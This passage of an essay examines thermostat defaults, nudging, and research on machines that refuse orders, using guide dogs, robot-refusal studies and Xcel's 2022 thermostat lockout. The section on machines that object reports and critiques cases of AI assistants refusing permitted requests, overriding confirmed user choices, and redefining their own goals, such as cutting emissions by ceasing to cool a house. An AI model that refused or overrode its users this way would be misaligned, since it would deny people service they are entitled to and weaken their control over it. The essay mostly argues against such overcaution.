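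Thaler and Sunstein can reply that the resident would have been subject to some default anyway. Hausman and Welch accept that circumstances always shape choices, but they see a difference between an accidental influence and one that somebody designs to get their way. This seems right, and it matters more when the maker of a thermostat programs the temperature to drift, which is optional, than when the maker picks a first temperature, which is unavoidable.

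Of the 235 Delaware students who answered Nelson-Poteet's survey, 54% regarded the default temperature as the recommended one, although an experimental schedule had set it in the treated rooms. After learning about the study, 36% agreed that it had tried to make decisions for them, but only 14.5% agreed that it had tried to manipulate them. Because so many people take a default for advice, a maker can't assume that saying nothing about it is harmless.

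An assistant could give the reason for each default, which would bring steering closer to persuasion. In a second experiment, Ostrovksy and colleagues added reasons based on comfort, money or the environment. The reasons changed participants' choices only slightly, and participants remained suspicious, especially when a reason clashed with what they already believed. Giving reasons may therefore do little to make a default more effective, but it would answer part of Hausman and Welch's complaint.

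### Planners who are wrong, or paid

Planners make mistakes too. Automatic enrolment in savings plans often came with a contribution rate of 3%. In one study that Sunstein and Thaler cite, most employees stayed at that rate, although fewer than 1% of those hired earlier had chosen it. Some would have saved more without automatic enrolment. A 76°F default could likewise raise the energy use of a household that would have chosen 79°F.

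The Delaware thermostats had a similar problem. Lowering the default lowered the temperature at which cooling came on as well as the one for heating. Cooling could then start in autumn in rooms near the top of the range, using up some of the energy that the default was meant to save. In a follow-up the next winter, the university lowered only the heating threshold. Energy use and operating costs fell by 28%, and weekly resets saved another 9%.

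Sunstein and Thaler grant that planners are as fallible as anyone else and may face pressure from private groups. Their safeguard is the right to opt out. But a default works because people don't opt out, so this safeguard is weakest where the default has the most influence. The OECD study found that employees corrected a default that was 2°C too cold but mostly put up with one that was 1°C too cold. This suggests that an easy exit limits how far a planner can go wrong, but that small errors, and small favours to a business partner, can last for years.

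Defaults that serve a seller may also do lasting damage to the grid. *Defaults* (2024) reports an experiment in which players drew on a shared resource with either a selfish or a generous amount preselected. The selfish default's effect lasted longer than the generous one's, and even cooperative players took more when they saw it than when they saw no default. If people respond to thermostats the same way, a maker that ships every unit set to 70°F to win over showroom customers will raise energy use among people who would happily have used less.

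A critic in Cato Unbound worries about a slippery slope from small restrictions to larger ones. A smoking ban on aeroplanes once seemed a reasonable middle ground, but later the middle ground moved to bans in bars and restaurants. Software updates could escalate a thermostat's defaults in the same way, with a 2°F drift one summer, 4°F the next, and a PIN required to opt out the year after. Sunstein and Thaler answer that an easy opt-out makes the slope much less steep. That works as long as opting out stays easy, so the maker should need the resident's consent before making it any harder.

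### Exits that are easy only on paper

Every Delaware student could undo the default by walking to the thermostat. Yet 24% of those surveyed had not known how to adjust it, and 27% believed it was not working correctly, though audits of the rooms found no broken thermostats. One student in an earlier pilot had tried the thermostat once, seen no effect and given up. In the survey, 83% said they would change the temperature more often if it were easier.

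These answers undermine the rule of choosing the default that the fewest people abandon. That rule counts a student as satisfied even if she doesn't change the setting because she thinks the thermostat is broken. Nelson-Poteet therefore leaves open whether the default made students better off. Complaints may be a better guide. An earlier pilot in warm weather ended after a week because so many students complained about their rooms.

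A maker should therefore test the exit on residents before drawing any conclusion from how rarely they use it. The test should check whether they can find the exit without help and whether they believe it worked. The device can help by confirming the change at once, since a room may take half an hour to feel different. Leaving should also be easy in practice, not just in the menu. A resident should not lose a reward for leaving too many events or need a code that a partner set.

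### Defaults tailored by AI

A single default for everybody will always suit some people badly. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, considers software that could tailor choices to each person, which he calls "choice engines". They would use AI to make up for missing information and for biases that lead people to impose costs on their future selves. Economists call these costs internalities. *AI, Reducing Internalities and Externalities* (Sunstein, 2024) gives buying appliances as an example.

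A choice engine might also account for harm to others, and nudge or even require consumers to do the same. Requiring it would go beyond libertarian paternalism, although Sunstein still insists on a high degree of freedom of choice. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) presents choice engines as compatible with the liberalism of Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek, because people remain free to choose.

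A thermostat default of 82°F between nine and five saves money in a house that is empty during those hours, but it is miserable for a nurse who works nights and sleeps until three. An assistant that learns the nurse's hours removes the problem without anybody having to program a schedule. But learning from behaviour can also preserve mistakes. If a household forgets to turn off the cooling when it goes out in June, the thermostat may learn to cool an empty house in July. To avoid this, the assistant has to decide which past choices to disregard, and it may disregard the wrong ones.

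Sunstein (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that choice engines might show behavioural biases of their own. According to Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, he also warns about manipulation and self-interested designers, and calls for regulation. *Brave New Nudge* raises a separate concern about choice engines that work as intended. If software predicts what a resident will want next year better than the resident can, the resident is still free to refuse, but Mill's argument that people know their own needs best no longer applies.

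Tailoring defaults to each household can also weaken the protection that an easy exit gives people. Suppose three households will tolerate a default that is 1°F, 2°F and 4°F warmer than they like before they bother to change it. If a uniform default is 2°F too warm, the least tolerant household opts out and the other two accept a combined 4°F of extra warmth. Tailored defaults can be 1°F, 2°F and 4°F too warm, for a total of 7°F, without anyone opting out. A maker that judges defaults by how few people abandon them would rate the tailored ones perfect, and a utility short of power would want them too.

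The same estimates would let an assistant keep each household at its preferred temperature and save energy only when everyone is out. So tailoring defaults answers the complaint that one setting can't suit everybody, but it makes the complaint about sellers more serious, because residents can't tell from the thermostat which goal the maker gave the software and can't usefully compare settings with a neighbour whose default is different.

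Asking people directly would show the difference. Once a season, the assistant could show the resident the temperatures it has been keeping and what they cost, then ask for a choice with nothing preselected. Sunstein and Reisch recommend this kind of active choosing when interested parties may have influenced the default. If all three households picked cooler settings than they had been living with, the maker would know they had been putting up with the default rather than choosing it.

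## The case for machines that object and sometimes refuse

If an assistant always obeys, or has defaults that are easy to override, a resident who insists on 68°F gets it almost at once. Many robotics researchers think a machine that carries out every order is unsafe, because people give orders without knowing everything that matters and the machine sometimes knows more. Their favourite example is the guide dog, which is trained to refuse commands that would put its handler in danger.

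### The dog at the kerb

A blind person and a guide dog share the decision to cross a road. According to The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs*, the handler listens to the traffic and says "forward", while the dog watches for cars that are turning or running a light. If crossing isn't safe, the dog disobeys until it is, which trainers call intelligent disobedience.

The Seeing Eye, America's first guide dog school, opened in 1929 and coined the term "intelligent disobedience". Pemberton (2019), in *Cocreating guide dog partnerships*, draws on the lectures of its head trainer, Jack Humphrey, to describe the school's methods. Police and army trainers of the period wanted unconditional obedience from German shepherds, but Humphrey wanted a guide dog to treat a command as a request and follow it only if it was safe. If a dog in training failed to stop at a kerb, the sighted instructor had to stumble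 off the kerb as a blind handler would, so that the dog learned it was responsible.

Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues (2017) interviewed 63 British guide dog owners for *She's a dog at the end of the day*. The owners valued safe behaviour around traffic above anything else a dog did well. Some dogs were unpredictable in traffic, though, and Guide Dogs for the Blind warns handlers in its *Guide Dog Class Lecture* that a dog may judge a situation differently than they do.

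*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the partnership as a mathematical game between a leader, who proposes actions, and a follower, who obeys or disobeys.

- The leader knows which actions reach the goal, but can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones that lead elsewhere. The follower can.
- The leader scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm.
- The follower scores 1 for blocking a harmful action, and −1 for blocking a harmless one or obeying a harmful one.
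- When the follower disobeys, nothing changes and the leader proposes again.

If a safe route to the goal exists, the leader and follower will reach it when both play optimally, even though the follower has the final say on every move. If none exists, they are in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, where the follower can keep scoring points for blocking harmful proposals while the leader makes no progress. An assistant scored this way could earn points every evening by refusing to light a heater that leaks carbon monoxide, while the resident is left in a cold house. It would have no incentive to suggest calling an engineer.

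The last rule of the game works better for a guide dog at a kerb than for a machine that controls a house. When the dog refuses to move, its handler stays somewhere safe. If a thermostat refuses to cool the house, the upstairs bedroom may keep getting hotter.

The guide dog is also a poor precedent for resisting users on behalf of the grid. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, reserve the term "intelligent disobedience" for a robot that disobeys to serve its handler's aims, such as an intelligent cane that directs its user around a blocked route. They contrast this with a robot that pursues unrelated aims, such as collecting research data. By their definition, a thermostat that holds a house at 78°F for the utility's sake is not practising intelligent disobedience unless the household wants to help the grid.

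### Five checks before accepting an order

A dog needs months of training to learn when to refuse. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, tried to write the decision down for robots. Before accepting an order, their robot should check that five conditions hold:

1. **Knowledge.** The robot has a method for carrying out the order.
2. **Capacity.** Its body is up to the task.
3. **Goal priority and timing.** It is free to act at that moment.
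4. **Social role and obligation.** Its relationship to the speaker obliges it to obey.
5. **Normative permissibility.** Obeying would not break a principle.

A logical rule uses the results of the last two checks: obl(*a*, *g*) ∧ ¬per(*a*, ¬*g*) ⇒ goal(*a*, *g*). In words, an agent *a* adopts a goal *g* if it is obligated to pursue *g* and not permitted to leave it undone.

Whether the robot must obey an order depends on who gives it. A supervisor can give ordinary orders, but only an administrator can give certain reserved ones. In a home, a guest might be able to change the temperature, while only the account holder could leave the utility's programme. The robot's permission to refuse comes from a single safety principle, under which it need not do anything that could possibly harm anyone, including itself.

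Briggs and Scheutz tested refusal on a small humanoid robot at the edge of a table. When the experimenter told it to walk forward, it declined because there was no support ahead. When the experimenter repeated the instruction, the robot replied that walking was unsafe. The experimenter then promised to catch it. The software treated the promise as an exception to the safety rule, and the robot walked off the edge into the experimenter's hands.

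The robot could not check the promise. The same two researchers admit in Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* that a malicious person could have tricked the robot into a damaging fall. A child could similarly trick a household assistant that accepts exceptions on trust by claiming that a parent has already agreed.

The article also shows why the checks are worth having at home. A distracted owner tells a robot to pour the olive oil, not realising that it is still beside a hot stove. A prankster in a park sends a carer robot to buy pizza while the old woman it looks after is asleep on a bench. The fifth check should stop the robot from pouring the oil, and the fourth should stop the carer robot from leaving to buy the pizza. Refusing would not override a considered choice by the person the robot serves in either case.

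### Disobedience at each level of autonomy

In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) proposes that machines consider the plan behind an order as well as the order itself. The machine keeps a standing objective, such as its user's safety, and works out what the user wants now and how they mean to get it. It then checks whether that plan conflicts with the standing objective or the user's current goal. If it does, the machine mediates, which may involve proposing an alternative, asking a question or, if necessary, overriding the order. For example, a guide robot could recognize that a left turn is safe in itself but leads to a crossing its handler can't manage, and suggest another route before they set off.

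Early objections of this kind could help on the hot afternoon. An assistant that knows at 2 pm about the 4 pm event, and that the resident always comes home wanting a cool house, could offer to cool it in advance. *R-HTN* (2026) describes planning software built on a similar idea. When a command would break one of its standing directives, the software changes the plan to avoid the violation while still trying to achieve what the user wanted.

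Mirsky also describes what disobedience would look like at six levels of autonomy. The household versions here are new.

| Level | Mirsky's example | A household version |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | A factory arm stops because its motor is faulty, which only looks like disobedience | The air conditioner trips a breaker |
| 1. Support | A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction | The assistant changes 58°F to 68°F after the resident has confirmed 58°F |
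| 2. Occasional autonomy | A robot vacuum refuses to continue when a small animal is in its path | The garage door won't close on a bicycle |
| 3. Limited autonomy | A surgical robot pauses a surgeon's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding | The assistant shuts off a heater that somebody lit by hand, because carbon monoxide is rising |
| 4. Full autonomy under constraints | A warehouse robot crosses a restricted zone in an emergency | The assistant heats the house past the resident's upper limit to stop the pipes freezing |
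| 5. Full autonomy | A digital farm manager switches to a crop outside its original mission | The assistant decides that its job is to cut emissions and stops cooling the house |

The level of autonomy is a poor guide to whether disobedience is justified. Few people would object to the vacuum sparing a hamster at level 2, but the grammar checker at level 1 overrules a user who has already considered and rejected the correction. The grammar checker example also contradicts Mirsky's own description of level 1, in which the user decides whether to accept a correction. It seems to matter more whether the user has the same information as the machine and how bad the harm would be.

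Mirsky also sets limits, saying that researchers should begin with settings where the machine and its user share objectives, define clearly where the machine may act alone, and leave ultimate control with its human designers. The last safeguard is less reassuring for a thermostat, whose designers may have a contract with the utility, so a resident would want some of that control too.

### Which refusals a user may overrule

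In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) focus on what happens after a machine refuses an instruction. They argue that the machine should always give its reasons, and that people must be able to overrule it in at least some situations, because autonomous machines are sometimes wrong.

Slavkovik and colleagues work from ten examples. In two of them a robot can't make a sandwich, because its battery is flat or because the kitchen has no food, so there is nothing to overrule. In another two, obeying would lead to serious direct harm. A robot guide dog won't cross on a green light because a driver is running the red, and a nurse robot sets aside one patient's request for water to help another who shows signs of cardiac arrest. In these two cases, the researchers write that the human "should not have a choice" to command the machine.

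They rank the other six by how acceptable it would be for a person to reject the refusal, starting with the least acceptable:

1. A robot taxi won't make an illegal U-turn for a passenger who needs to get to hospital, and the passenger forces it to.
2. A robot taxi won't drive off-road, which is safe for the passenger but would damage the car.
3. A robot taxi won't make an illegal U-turn on an empty street.
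4. An assistant won't write and send phishing emails.
5. A home robot won't fetch a beer because its owner is an alcoholic.
6. A cleaning robot won't mop up a spill because another robot is due to do it.

The ordering is odd because, taken literally, it makes forcing a machine to send phishing emails more acceptable than forcing a taxi to turn round and go to a hospital.

From these cases, Slavkovik and colleagues derive a sequence in which the machine checks whether an order is feasible, whether it is safe, whether it violates a norm, and whether carrying it out would be efficient. If the machine refuses at any stage, it gives its reason, and the user may try to overrule it. Whether the user succeeds depends on the reason for the refusal. The middle column below gives their answers, with household cases added.

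| Reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? | A household case |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | No | The air conditioner has no power |
| Danger to the user | Yes | A resident who lives alone wants the leaking heater on |
| Danger to the surroundings | No | The same heater, with a parent asleep upstairs |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency | The setting could damage the compressor |
| Unethical | Yes | A resident wants to listen in on a guest through a speaker |
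| Antisocial | Yes | A resident wants loud music on the patio at 3 am |
| Illegal | Yes | A landlord wants to cut off a tenant's heating to force payment of rent |
| Inefficient | In an emergency | The dishwasher is due to run later anyway |

"Surroundings" here means other people and things nearby, not the climate. Slavkovik and colleagues give a firm "no" because a bystander, unlike an operator, can't consent to the risk. A user can overrule a refusal made on legal or ethical grounds only if they understand that a violation will occur and accept liability for it.

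The paper's table allows the blind owner to overrule the guide dog because the danger is to the owner, although the earlier discussion of the examples denied the owner that choice. The two positions can be partly reconciled. Slavkovik and colleagues defend the table by mentioning a surgeon who knowingly accepts the risk of an operation, whereas the owner at the crossing doesn't know about the car and has no time to be told. So a workable rule might be that the machine holds firm until the user understands the danger and then gives way, which is close to Mill's treatment of the unsafe bridge. The two positions still conflict over the resident who knows about the carbon monoxide and wants the heater on anyway, whom the machine would obey under the table but not under the discussion of the examples.

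The ranking and the table also conflict on efficiency. The cleaning robot's refusal ranks last, so it should be the easiest to overrule, but according to the table, people can overrule such refusals only in an emergency.

A larger problem is that an assistant can often classify the same harm in different ways. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), which tests AI agents on ordinary and harmful tasks, includes a landlord who uses smart-home controls to harass a tenant into paying. The landlord can overrule the assistant by accepting liability if it classifies this as illegal, but not if it classifies a cold flat in January as a danger to the tenant. The tenant hasn't consented in either case, and neither have the people who receive the phishing emails. The argument from consent should therefore cover any serious harm to third parties, however the assistant classifies it.

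### 68°F at 4 pm, and a beer

On the hot afternoon, the order for 68°F passes Briggs and Scheutz's first three checks, and it passes the fourth if the resident has the authority to leave the event. The high price is not a reason to refuse, because it isn't a harm under their safety principle. The assistant could refuse because cold air could *possibly* harm the frail parent asleep upstairs. But staying at 78°F could possibly harm the parent too, and the checks don't cover the effects of refusing, since they were designed for a robot that is safe as long as it stands still.

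Under Mirsky's method, the assistant would probably object and offer an alternative. It could set the upstairs to 72°F if the house has separate zones, or ask whether the parent is comfortable. How strongly it objects depends on its standing objective. The order conflicts with that objective if the maker has written "support the grid" into it, but probably doesn't if the objective is the household's welfare.

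Under Slavkovik and colleagues' table, whether the resident can overrule a refusal depends on how the refusal is classified. A refusal for the parent's sake would stand whatever the resident wanted. If the assistant classifies leaving the event as antisocial, the resident can overrule it after some discussion. If it treats the event as a prior commitment that takes priority, the resident can overrule it only in an emergency. That would make a weak reason for refusing harder to overrule than a danger to the resident's own life, and it would break California's requirement that occupants can change the setpoint during an event.

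Slavkovik and colleagues credit the beer example to *Roboethics as a Design Challenge* (2022), whose abstract mentions an underage family member asking for alcohol. The version with an alcoholic appeared earlier, in a poll described in Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015). In the poll, Emma is 68, an alcoholic, and too unwell to fetch things for herself. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells her care robot to bring her a drink.

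Briggs and Scheutz's safety principle covers harm to anyone, so their robot could refuse Emma the drink, though it might relent if she claimed that her doctor allows one a day. Mirsky's robot would notice that the drink conflicts with its aim of keeping her well, and could suggest something else or ask about it. Mirsky doesn't settle whether one drink is harmful enough to justify an override. Refusing may not be the safe choice, since a heavy drinker who stops suddenly can become dangerously ill.

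Slavkovik and colleagues are clearer about the beer than about the guide dog. Their ranking and their table both suggest that the robot may object, citing Emma's health or its own ethics, but that she can overrule it and it should then fetch the beer. One respondent to the poll proposed something similar, a mode in which the robot refuses once or twice and then obeys. Mill would also have the robot fetch the beer, though he would allow it to plead with her first.

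An underage drinker should get a different answer, but the table alone doesn't provide one, because it lists illegality as a reason that users can overrule. Slavkovik and colleagues also require anyone overruling the machine to have the authority to do so, and that requirement stops a 15-year-old.

### False alarms

A machine that refuses dangerous orders will also refuse some harmless ones. *When Robots Say No* (2025) measured this in simulation over 100 episodes. A robot that always complied had an unsafe rate of 70.2%. A simple rule that refused risky commands cut the rate to 25.8%, with 10.6 refusals per episode, 91% of them justified. A robot trained by trial and error cut it to 0.5%, but refused 19.2 times per episode, and only 78% of those refusals were justified. That is roughly four unjustified refusals per episode, compared with one under the simple rule.

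The simulation was full of dangerous commands, but they are rare in a home, so false alarms make up a much bigger share of refusals there. Suppose one order in 1,000 is dangerous, and an assistant refuses every dangerous order but also 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 orders, it will refuse about 11, ten of them by mistake.

Better models will make fewer mistakes, but they also have to detect danger while they are acting. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests AI-controlled robots on 91 hazardous household scenes. It compares how often a model refuses an instruction with how often it labels the same instruction risky when asked only for a yes-or-no answer. In 34 scenes the instruction doesn't reveal the harm, so the model has to find it in the scene. A thermostat with one sensor in the hall would miss many such hazards and misread others.

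Designers can reduce false alarms by checking fewer orders. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest refusing only orders from a fixed list, or running the full sequence of checks only when something crosses a threshold. A machine could also learn when to check, though it might learn badly. For a home, a short list seems most sensible. It should include orders to disable a carbon monoxide detector but not orders to set the thermostat to 68°F.

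The harm from each false alarm depends mostly on how the user can answer it. Ten unnecessary questions in 1,000 orders are a small nuisance, but ten lockouts that each last until 7 pm would leave a household uncomfortable for many hours. Tone matters too, and Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue that a refusal should be only as blunt as the violation is severe, so a remark about the price should be much gentler than a warning about gas.

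### Liability for obeying and for refusing

Slavkovik and colleagues want a user who overrules a machine to show authority and accept liability. This has some appeal for a surgeon or a factory supervisor, but it is harder to take seriously at home. A tired resident who says "yes, fine" to a speaker has hardly weighed a legal risk, and can't accept liability in any way that helps a parent who comes to harm upstairs.

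The authority check is more useful. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* also lists a person who still has access and uses it to harass a former partner. The assistant's refusal does little to protect the partner if anyone who knows the right phrase can overrule it.

Robohub's *RO-MAN 2021 Roboethics Competition* (2021) notes that companies would be liable for harm done by a socially inappropriate home robot. A cautious company may therefore make its assistant refuse more often. But a company could also be blamed for a refusal, for example if its thermostat kept a sick person's home at 85°F because a request for cooling looked suspicious. Liability only for obeying would push companies towards refusing too often, so they would have more reason to get the decision right if they were also liable for harmful refusals.

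### Who wrote the norms

Somebody has to choose the principles on which a machine refuses. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) shows how much that choice matters with the example of a rescue vehicle that a user sends to save John. The vehicle can divert to Sheila on the way, but John will then die before it reaches him.

A utilitarian agent, which adds up the expected benefits, diverts to Sheila, and John dies. A second utilitarian agent, with an added rule against entering hazardous areas, takes a different route, but the outcome is the same. A "dutiful" agent helps others only when it can still complete its assigned task, so it rescues John and afterwards picks up a third victim, Max. All three agents depart from strict obedience for moral reasons, but the user who sent them would probably be content only with the dutiful one.

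The dutiful agent is a promising model for a thermostat. It would cool the house as ordered and help the grid when doing so doesn't disadvantage the resident, for instance by running the dishwasher at midnight. A utilitarian thermostat, by contrast, might leave one household hot to spare its neighbours a power cut.

Norms can also favour one member of a household. Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021) describes a contest to design a robot for a home with a single mother, her teenage daughter, the daughter's boyfriend, a baby and a dog. The only full entry, a robot called Jeeves, acted as an extension of the mother. It would not bring the boyfriend alcohol unless the mother asked for it, and it would not give the baby chocolate while the dog was in the room.

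The judges found gaps in these rules, according to Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021). One asked what would happen if the mother was drunk and made a bad decision. Another asked whether the robot should still keep the mother's gun from the daughter if an armed thief broke in. In a poll of 172 people, about 60% disliked the assumption that the mother's choices are always good. One participant wondered what the robot would do if two parents disagreed. A household assistant would face the same problem if one adult wanted the thermostat at 68°F and another wanted it at 76°F.

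Ownership alone doesn't settle whether a robot should obey. In the 2015 poll about Emma, which drew 325 responses, more than three quarters thought the robot should obey her at least sometimes if she owned it, compared with fewer than half if somebody else did. But people split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter. One respondent suggested that the patient and the doctor program the robot together. Emma would then have helped write the rule that keeps the drink from her, and the robot could refuse her based on her own earlier decision.

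## The case for holding users to an earlier agreement

A device may also refuse its user because the user agreed in advance that it should. Emma, the alcoholic in the care-robot poll, could make such an agreement with her doctor, and many thousands of households have made one with a utility that pays to adjust their thermostats. On this view, a thermostat that stays at 78°F at 4 pm is carrying out the resident's own decision. Supporters have to show only that the resident knowingly agreed and that the agreement still holds, not that the device knows better than the resident.

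### Ulysses at the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He orders his crew to plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), made the story the standard example of precommitment, an agreement made now that limits one's choices later. Elster presented precommitment as a rational way for people to deal with irrationality they can foresee in themselves.

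The economist Thomas Schelling collected modern cases in the 1980s. A clinic in Denver let people addicted to cocaine deposit a letter confessing to their drug use, which the clinic would send if a random test came back positive. A doctor might address the letter to the board that licensed him. Schelling didn't think people should always be held to their earlier decisions. A woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetic may ask for it during labour, and he saw no general rule for deciding which request to honour.

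The closest working example of such an agreement comes from psychiatry. In a self-binding directive, a person with bipolar disorder writes, while well, that doctors should treat them in a future episode even if they object at the time. Dutch law provides for such directives. When Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed 565 people with bipolar disorder in the UK, 82% endorsed the idea, and the main reason they gave was that illness distorted their thinking. People who have been through earlier episodes can describe the warning signs, and a doctor can check whether those signs have appeared.

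A resident who wants 68°F at 4 pm is only hot. The wish isn't a symptom of illness, and there is no doctor to consult about whether it is genuine. Few people seem to join thermostat programmes to protect themselves from their own later wishes. Xcel Energy, a utility that serves Colorado and several other states, runs a programme called AC Rewards. In an evaluation by the consultancy Guidehouse, attached to Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022), the most common reasons for joining were to lower bills (64%), receive the bill credit (55%) and save energy (53%). These customers had sold Xcel Energy some control over their thermostats, so the argument for holding them to the deal depends mainly on what they owe the company.

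Even Mill, who thought people should have some freedom to back out of almost any agreement, made an exception for agreements about money or money's worth. A thermostat programme falls only partly under the exception, because the customer receives money but gives up control over the temperature at home.

### Why a utility pays for a promise

Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, as O'Connor (2026) explains in *Electricity Demand Response*, a briefing for Colorado's legislature. If demand exceeds supply, a utility may have to impose rolling blackouts. To avoid this, utilities keep power plants that stand idle for most of the year. Cuts in demand can replace some of that capacity, but only if those cuts still happen on the hottest day.

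South Dakota's utility regulator raised this problem in 2019, when Xcel wanted to bring AC Rewards to the state. It asked why customers should get a rebate if they could opt out. Xcel replied that it would track opt-outs and might remove customers who abused them (Xcel Energy, *Data Request No. 1-22*, 2019). The regulator also asked whether everyone could opt out at once. Xcel answered that they could during ordinary events, but not during mandatory events, which it could call if the regional grid operator required them (Xcel Energy, *Data Request No. 2-5*, 2019).

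A lockout preserves the demand cuts that a utility would lose when households opt out. As a rough calculation, suppose 22,000 homes can each cut their demand by 1 kilowatt, for a total of 22 megawatts. In Guidehouse's surveys after three Colorado events in 2020, 20% of respondents said they had opted out. At that rate, 17.6 megawatts would remain. Among respondents who knew an event had taken place, 44% said they had opted out. If every household knew and 44% opted out, only 12.3 megawatts would remain. That figure is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary event, since the people who notice tend to be the ones who feel hot, but it may not be on an exceptionally hot day.

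The utility could get its 22 megawatts without a lockout by enrolling about 39,000 homes and expecting 44% to leave. Other utilities already operate without lockouts. Seattle City Light's *TempWise Pilot Program FAQ* promises that the utility will never override a customer's decision to opt out, and Sacramento's programme always allows user overrides. But Colorado customers receive $100 for enrolling and $25 a year, so the extra 17,000 or so homes would cost about $1.7 million at the start and $430,000 a year. A lockout saves the utility money, and it could pay some of that to the customers who accept one.

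### The lockout of 30 August 2022

Xcel's AC Rewards had run in Colorado for six years by the summer of 2022. In the 2020 season, Xcel called 15 events of four or six hours. It cooled homes for two hours before each event, then raised thermostat setpoints by 4°F. Customers could leave an event by changing the temperature.

On Tuesday 30 August 2022, Xcel locked about 22,000 customers out of their thermostats for hours, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. The temperature had climbed into the 90s, air conditioners were running hard, and a power plant in Pueblo had an unexpected outage. Tony Talarico tried to turn up the cooling in his partner's home in Arvada and found the thermostat fixed at 78 or 79°F, with a message about an energy emergency. Other customers wrote on social media that their homes had reached 88°F.

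Xcel had never before stopped AC Rewards customers in Colorado from overriding an event, but it had reserved the power to do so. WPXI (2022) reported that customers could opt out except in rare system emergencies. Xcel's 2019 terms for Minnesota include a similar exception, distinguishing "Voluntary Events" from "Mandatory Events". Xcel can call a mandatory event only after a grid coordinator declares a Level 2 alert, meaning that a supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected demand. This is a good rule because the company that benefits from the lockout doesn't decide alone when there is an emergency.

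Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, defended the lockout by pointing out that customers had chosen to join the programme for the incentives. He told Denver7 that the lockout was "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time" but helped everybody. Talarico replied that, to him, an emergency meant a danger to life or limb, such as a massive wildfire.

Romine could have made a stronger case by comparing the lockout with a blackout. A house held at 79°F still has cooling, but a blackout cuts it off entirely, including for people who never took money from the utility. However, 22,000 homes are under 2% of Xcel's 1.3 million electric customers in Colorado. At a kilowatt each, they may have prevented a blackout or made very little difference. No one can tell which unless Xcel publishes how close the grid was to blackouts.

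A house that reaches 88°F with its thermostat at 79°F probably has a weak air conditioner, a hot upper floor, or a device that switches the compressor off at intervals, which Xcel's Minnesota terms also permit. Those terms set no maximum indoor temperature or time limit for a mandatory event, so a customer who thought they had agreed to a few degrees of extra heat could have had a much hotter house.

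### After the lockout

A week later, Romine told Denver7 that there might be more events if the heat continued, and agreed that Xcel should communicate better. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reports over 6,300 new AC Rewards participants in the first nine months of 2022, more than 1,000 of whom joined after the program began accepting Google Nest thermostats. Only one of those months came after the lockout, so the figure is weak evidence of whether the lockout discouraged people from joining.

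The payments in Colorado are still $100 and $25 a year, but EnergyHub, which handles enrolment, tells customers that they stay in complete control and can "opt out of any event, any time", which would rule out a lockout. Google makes Nest owners a similar promise, though it also warns on its sign-up page that Xcel may call "critical" events at any hour. Xcel may have given up its power to lock thermostats, or may just not mention it in the advertising.

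A complaint that spread online in August 2026 makes the second possibility more plausible. A Colorado woman said in a video that her thermostat was at 79°F and displayed a warning that she was "not allowed" to lower it because the regional grid was under stress. She acknowledged that the programme was voluntary, but thought households with infants or elderly people should be able to opt out more easily. The Daily Dot's *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* (2026) reported the video but could not confirm the details. One commenter objected that she had taken the money and now wanted back what she had signed away.

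Xcel also has ways to cut demand without controlling customers' thermostats. On 7 August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) asked Colorado customers to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher and wait until after 10 pm to use large appliances. This could reduce the risk of rotating power cuts, according to the City of Evans notice *Xcel Energy encouraging power conservation amidst heat wave*. Denver7's *Xcel Energy asks customers in Colorado to cut back power use* describes more recent texts from Xcel, which ask people to use less power between 4 and 8 pm, when prices are higher, on days above 90°F. Some customers find the hours inconvenient, but anyone who needs cooling then can pay the higher price for it.

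### What customers thought they had signed

Romine's defence works only if customers understood the deal. In September 2020, Guidehouse surveyed 54 people who had just joined. More than two thirds knew the programme was meant to ease strain on the grid, but only 10% expected events during the hours stated on Xcel's website. Over half expected a change of 2 or 3°F, but the actual change was 4°F. Forty percent expected an email before events, which the website had offered but Xcel did not send. The sample was small, but people this unsure about ordinary events can't have known much about a type of event that had never happened.

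People who write self-binding directives know what an episode is like, but experience with AC Rewards probably left customers with a worse understanding of the emergency terms. Over several summers, they had learned that they could end an event by touching the thermostat. Talarico said that he could normally override a message like the one he saw, but the emergency terms did not allow it.

Guidehouse told Xcel to explain how often events happened and how long they lasted, but also to "promote customer control of devices" in its marketing. Xcel said in April 2022 that it would improve its communications about enrolment and events, and four months later it locked the thermostats. Techdirt's *Colorado Residents Lose Control Of Their ‘Smart’ Thermostats* (2022) concluded that customers hadn't really known what they were signing up for. That fits the survey, though customers who never read the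 terms are still partly responsible for not knowing them.

Some utilities that Guidehouse interviewed enrol people by default when they buy a thermostat online, unless the buyer unticks a box. A person who did nothing at the checkout has not bound themselves as Ulysses did. Thaler and Sunstein's defence of defaults doesn't cover this practice either if the programme includes lockouts, because the customer can't easily leave when it matters most.

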